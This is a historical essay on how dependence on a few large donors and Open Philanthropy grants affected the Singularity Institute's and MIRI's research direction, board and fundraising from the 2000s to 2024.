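In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, more than seven times what MIRI had received in contributions in 2013. The institute invited researchers to apply for the money. Karnofsky was by then running the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs. He briefly wondered whether the field now had enough support without his. After studying the call for proposals closely, Open Philanthropy added its own money, then hired Daniel Dewey, formerly of the Oxford institute, to survey the field.

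Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI was for $500,000, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates it to August 2016. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was Open Philanthropy's main source of money, so the grant still came from one couple's fortune. But the couple had staff to examine the recipient, and the staff arranged reviews of five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best from 2015 and 2016. Open Philanthropy found the work especially hard to evaluate and made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research".

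Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) explains why the first grant was not larger. The staff saw value in MIRI's work, but they were not convinced that its approach was as valuable as other research on AI safety, and they found its technical quality hard to judge. By 2016, then, Open Philanthropy's doubts were mostly about the research, whereas Karnofsky's in 2012 had covered the whole organisation.

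MIRI (2016) called the $500,000 its largest grant so far and its second-largest single contribution, which suggests that McCaleb's gift was still the largest. The grant equalled 28 per cent of MIRI's spending that year. MIRI hoped that the grant, $300,000 from Blake Borgeson and continued support from other donors would let it double its research team.

The second grant, in 2017, was for $3.75 million over three years, almost exactly what all of the institute's donors together had given from 2010 to 2013. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the funder aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. It usually avoided giving any organisation more than half of its budget, so that recipients would stay independent and funders could coordinate. The yearly payment of $1.25 million equalled 59 per cent of MIRI's spending in 2017 but only 34 per cent in 2018,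 because MIRI grew quickly.

In 2024 MIRI spent $6,508,701, more than nine times as much as in 2013. Its donors gave $595,907 that year, less than in 2011, and it covered most of the difference from savings. In 2011 staff had told Karnofsky that building a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year. MIRI's budget had reached that level by 2024, but by then it was trying to persuade governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

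## How reliance on a few donors affected the work

With so few backers, the Singularity Institute might simply have worked on whatever those backers wanted. This could have happened in four ways, each of which would have left different evidence:

- Donors could have chosen projects. Gifts would then have come with restrictions, and projects would have started when a donor arrived and ended when the donor left.
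- Staff could have guessed what donors would like. Nobody would have given an order, but staff would have justified projects by their effect on supporters.
- Fundraising could have taken time away from research, or pushed the institute towards activities that brought in money.
- Donors could have joined the board, where they could vote on budgets and appoint the person in charge.

Donors may have influenced what the staff worked on, or Yudkowsky and the other directors may have chosen the work and attracted donors who already agreed with them. Donors and staff would usually want the same things in either case, so their agreement is weak evidence for either explanation. Their disagreements are better evidence, as is whether decisions came before or after the money.

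One of the clearest effects of money came when the institute lost the Atkinses as donors. Five months after they stopped paying for Yudkowsky's fellowship, he told supporters that the institute needed an executive director. Tyler Emerson later brought in the outreach that Brian Atkins had been content to leave to others. The couple still had their votes on the board, so the change followed the loss of their money. The institute needed new donors, and outreach was a way to find them.

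### OpenCog as a project for donors

OpenCog, the AI project that Ben Goertzel led as the institute's director of research, appears to have been chosen to please funders. It began the year after the large gifts of 2007, and Thiel, the largest donor, later remembered the institute as wanting faster progress in AI. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the institute began paying a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time developer, Joel Pitt, in January 2008. Goertzel's company, Novamente, contributed staff and other resources.

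The donations therefore came before the spending, but there is no sign that Thiel or anyone else asked the institute to fund OpenCog. Google also paid for work on the project. Its *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) describes support for 11 students that summer, far more people than the institute was paying.

There is better evidence that the institute had potential supporters in mind. In his late 2008 essay *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky argued that the reason people give for dismissing an idea is often not the real one. He thought people who ignored him because he had no PhD would find another reason if he got one. He applied this to the institute in a passage that has since been removed from the essay, but that LessWrong readers quoted. Some people had said they would not support an organisation that wrote no code, and the institute had started OpenCog. Others had complained about Yudkowsky's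 lack of credentials, and it had appointed Goertzel, who had a doctorate. Yudkowsky wrote that neither step made much difference, but that association with famous people such as Thiel and Kurzweil did seem to raise the institute's credibility.

Yudkowsky's account suggests that staff were at least partly trying to anticipate donors' tastes. It may not fully describe Emerson's reasons, since Yudkowsky was using the example to show that such efforts fail. Someone speaking for the institute later said that funding Goertzel's project had been Emerson's idea and that the director's title had been Emerson's mistake.

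Support for OpenCog fell sharply when Michael Vassar took over from Emerson in early 2009. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) says the institute decided OpenCog was no longer within its focus. He gave up his title because he had never directed any of the institute's other research. People had occasionally discussed running the two efforts together, but it never happened.

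Goertzel writes that the institute had stopped practical work because many of its researchers believed that anyone who built an advanced AI without first proving it safe would probably wipe out humanity. His explanation does not mention donors. Someone who holds this belief should not build such an AI or publish instructions for building one. Goertzel disagreed. He doubted that any practical system could be proved safe, and wanted to build simple early ones, such as "artificial toddlers", and study their behaviour. He remained an adviser to the institute and praised its conferences, so his account was probably not motivated by a grudge.

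Thiel's later gifts support Goertzel's account. If Thiel had been paying for code, he would probably have given less once the institute lost interest in OpenCog, but in 2010 he gave twice as much as in 2007. A shortage of money may still have contributed to the decision, because the institute had run a deficit in 2008 and Vassar may have wanted to spend less on programmers.

### A list of projects that few donors bought

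The institute also published a long list of things it might do with more money. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), which a blog reposted that April, sets out eight areas of work. They include:

- AGISim, a simulated world in which researchers could test an AI's intelligence and its ethics
- a program for talking to AIs in Lojban, an artificial language based on logic
- a translation of Mizar, an online library of mathematics, into a form that theorem-proving programs could use
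- a programming language that would be fast enough for AI and would let programmers prove that their code was correct

The institute estimated that one qualified person could translate Mizar in six months. This would have cost less than Thiel gave in any year for which his gift is known, but there is no sign that anyone paid for it. Donors had shown the same lack of interest in the proposals offered in the 2010 drive.

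The list shows Goertzel's influence far more clearly than any donor's. It cites his work on how an AI might develop in stages, as a child does, mentions Novamente's design, and includes a promise of robust tools for everyone building such systems. That promise was badly out of date by the time the blog reposted the list, because staff now feared that publishing such work could be dangerous, and their own research was mostly theoretical.

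One question on the list, about the conditions under which an AI's goals would stay the same while it rewrote its own code, lasted much longer. In 2011, staff told Karnofsky that almost the same question was one of their main ones. In 2013, MIRI counted *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a paper about this problem, among the year's accomplishments. Yudkowsky had been interested in self-improving AI since the founding, when the Atkinses were paying him. Interest in the problem continued through several changes of donor, which is hard to explain if donors were setting the research agenda.

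### Readers, recruits and donors

By 2003 Yudkowsky was planning to write about rationality to attract programmers, long before his readers became an important source of money. In 2009 the institute described LessWrong as a key place to find recruits. According to Timelines, many participants in the Visiting Fellows programme discovered the institute through LessWrong.

Yudkowsky's essays brought in most of the larger donors whom MIRI surveyed around 2013. This shows how the rival explanation could work, because people who had read hundreds of his essays before giving had little need to change what he was working on, and those who disagreed with the essays mostly never became donors.

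Some donors influenced the research by working on it before they backed a fundraising drive. Rolf Nelson and Henrik Jonsson co-wrote papers that the institute's researchers presented at conferences in July and October 2009, and both helped fund the match that opened that December. In November 2012 Mihály Bárász spent a week working on a problem in Friendly AI with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Marcello Herreshoff. The following month MIRI, still under its old name, listed him among the eight backers of its winter drive.

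In 2011 the institute's staff decided to replace the Visiting Fellows programme with a rationality camp, although they believed the programme had almost paid for itself in donations. This suggests that the institute didn't favour work just because it raised money, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because its camps also attracted donors such as Brandon Reinhart.

### The Persistent Problems Group

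The Persistent Problems Group, Vassar's planned panel of experts on subjects such as nutrition, had no obvious connection with AI. Jasen Murray understood the plan to be more ambitious than a review of existing research. He thought promising young scientists would work on experiments full time without having to teach or apply for grants.

Karnofsky told staff that he wanted to see impressive achievements before he could trust the team. Staff answered that the group was another way to show their competence. They said it would be useful in itself and would also demonstrate that some people are better than others at making sense of the world. They also described academic publishing as a way to gain prestige. Both plans were therefore partly attempts to impress outsiders, including people who might recommend the institute to donors. But there were limits to what staff would do to impress people,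 and they rejected Karnofsky's suggestion of patents and commercial software.

Staff described the Persistent Problems Group before anyone had funded it, saying that it needed money and "may or may not operate under the SIAI umbrella". One reader of *SIAI* couldn't see how the group served the institute's mission, and the interview left them less hopeful about the institute. Another asked why the panel would do better than the survey articles that scientists already publish.

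By December 2012 the institute's published accomplishments and plans did not include the group. Donors may have prevented it by not funding it, but Vassar, whose idea it was, also left that year, and the project was unlikely to continue without him. He and Tallinn founded MetaMed, a company close to his original idea, so at least one of the institute's donors was willing to support this kind of work elsewhere.

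### Donors on the board

By April 2011, three of the institute's five board members were recent major donors. If they agreed, they could outvote the other two, Vassar (the president) and Yudkowsky (the main researcher), and could dismiss Vassar. A foundation that makes a grant can threaten not to renew it, but it normally cannot dismiss the recipient's president.

There is little evidence of how the three donors on the board used their power. The board's known actions around that time concerned management, such as reviewing bank transactions after the theft. Its most important decision was probably to appoint Luke Muehlhauser executive director in November 2011, seven months after he started as an intern. He reformed the institute's management and led its move into mathematics. If the three donors were still on the board, their votes could have decided the appointment, though their choice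 of director would have affected the research only indirectly.

Putting donors on the board also helped, because people who have given a lot of their own money have a strong reason to watch the accounts. The institute had badly needed someone to do that in 2009. But donors are poor substitutes for outside reviewers, because they already believe in the project. The practice continued for many years, and one of MIRI's recent tax returns, on ProPublica, lists Edwin Evans and Blake Borgeson as unpaid directors.

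### The turn to mathematics

The institute announced its change of direction in the appeal that opened on 6 December 2012. It said that it had spent the previous 12 years largely on building a movement, and had succeeded well enough to "pivot to research". It said it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. This account simplified the institute's history, since in the first few years Yudkowsky had been designing an AI and the institute had tried to create a programming language for it.

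Some of the new work was done before the money that paid for most of it arrived. The first workshop took place from 11 to 18 November, and its participants thought they had made enough progress for one to three papers. The winter drive opened and the sale of the Summit closed in December, and Jed McCaleb's large gift arrived about a year later. Thiel had been giving for years, but there is no sign in his known gifts that he paid for mathematics in particular.

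Tallinn and Karnofsky had already asked for something like this change. Muehlhauser replied to Karnofsky's May 2012 post that the institute was already going through comprehensive changes, so the post cannot have started all of them, though it may have encouraged them. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's agreement with many of the criticisms significantly in the institute's favour, which gave staff a reason to keep improving.

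Neither donor got quite what he had asked for. MIRI worked on logic and decision theory, which were closer to what Yudkowsky had wanted to study all along, and built neither the tripwires Tallinn wanted nor commercial products. Tallinn did value the decision theory, but MIRI was already working on it when he endorsed it.

The sale of the Summit is a better test because it brought in a large sum that did not come from donors. The board could have spent the money on almost anything within the institute's mission, and the institute earmarked most of it for Friendly AI researchers. This is strong evidence that its leaders wanted the research for its own sake. If donors still held a majority of the board seats, they must have agreed with the choice or at least allowed it.

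The sale also removed a way to meet possible donors. Joshua Fox, quoted in Timelines, welcomed it, saying the Summit had always been "off-topic". Some staff left as the work changed. Michael Anissimov, who had handled media, left in January 2013. Ioven Fables, an executive assistant, left in April because the move to research had changed MIRI's needs.

Funding affected how researchers worked more than what they studied. In 2013 MIRI spent far less than Muehlhauser thought a proper research team would need. It mostly brought mathematicians together for workshops and planned to recruit a full-time team over several years. By that summer it had released six papers. With larger donors it could have hired more people sooner, but there is little reason to think they would have worked on a different problem.

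### Donors who wanted different things

Thiel wanted faster progress in AI, while Tallinn feared it and wanted tools to control it. Both kept giving to the institute even though it did not do what either of them most wanted. In the winter of 2010–11, Tallinn backed a general donation match that did not pay for the tripwires he wanted.

Relying on several large donors with different hopes probably gave staff more freedom than relying on one. It may also have made vagueness useful, since Thiel might have lost interest sooner if the institute had told every supporter plainly that it was no longer trying to build an AI. But the institute did make the change public. It rewrote the purpose stated on its tax returns and discussed its fears openly on LessWrong, so Thiel may just not have been paying close attention.

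The institute sometimes passed up money too. In early 2011 it had no immediate plans to seek more funding, and it applied for no grants until late 2013. That winter it sent undecided donors to the Center for Applied Rationality. These choices suggest that fundraising did not dictate what the institute did.

### What private money made possible, and its costs

Few grant agencies would have paid for this work. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel recalls that raising money for general AI was "very, very, very hard" for most of his career. He asked hundreds of possible funders and dealt with each as quickly as he could so he could get back to research. He wrote the essay after the US government released its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who gave Goertzel's projects about $360,000 over some 17 years. Goertzel says Epstein suggested ideas but never tried to control the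 work.

A few large donors spared Yudkowsky much of the work of fundraising. In 2002 he had to look for replacement funding himself, but from 2004 other people did most of the fundraising. Thiel's $250,000 in 2010 equaled about 177 gifts of the average size in the 2011–12 winter drive. Relying on a few people therefore probably left more time for research, as long as they kept giving.

Goertzel's experience also shows how easily a small project can fail to check its donors. He accepted Epstein's account of the 2008 conviction without investigating it, partly because well-known scientists still associated with Epstein. Working mainly from old emails, Goertzel says that Epstein gave the Singularity Institute $2,000 for a videographer in 2009, which was too little to affect its research. Harvard and MIT also accepted gifts from Epstein, which shows that large institutions did not reliably screen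 donors either, despite having more staff to ask where money came from.

Unrestricted gifts also let the institute change direction quickly. It could abandon Flare, stop supporting OpenCog and replace the Fellows programme without asking a funder to approve a new plan. MIRI continued to change direction quickly after 2013. It published 75 conversations, mostly interviews with experts, in two years, but gave them lower priority in mid-2014 because each new one seemed less useful.

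This freedom also made it easier to abandon projects. When Karnofsky asked why the institute had produced so few impressive results, staff answered that it had often changed course, and gave the Flare programming language as an example. A university funder might have insisted that the institute finish Flare or publish what it had learned. The Oxford researchers, who had such funders, published much more but also spent time on less relevant work.

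The institute's donors rarely asked for that sort of evidence. Tallinn admitted he knew little about its research results, and Reinhart decided to give more while still wondering whether anyone was working on the areas listed on its website. More demanding donors might have forced the institute to explain its work sooner, or might have stopped giving before it had any results to show.

Thin reserves before 2013 made the second outcome dangerous. One LessWrong commenter guessed that most young charities with such inexperienced managers soon close because they never find a donor like Peter Thiel. The donors may have influenced the work most by keeping Yudkowsky's project going when other ideas about AI risk had no comparable support, which they could do without ever telling him what to study.

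In summer 2013, MIRI was planning endowments to pay for research posts over the long term, so that its researchers would depend less on each year's donations. At least one later donor seems to have worried about the same problem. Yudkowsky has said that he received a gift of cryptocurrency directly rather than through MIRI, and understood that it was partly meant to give him enough savings to speak more freely.
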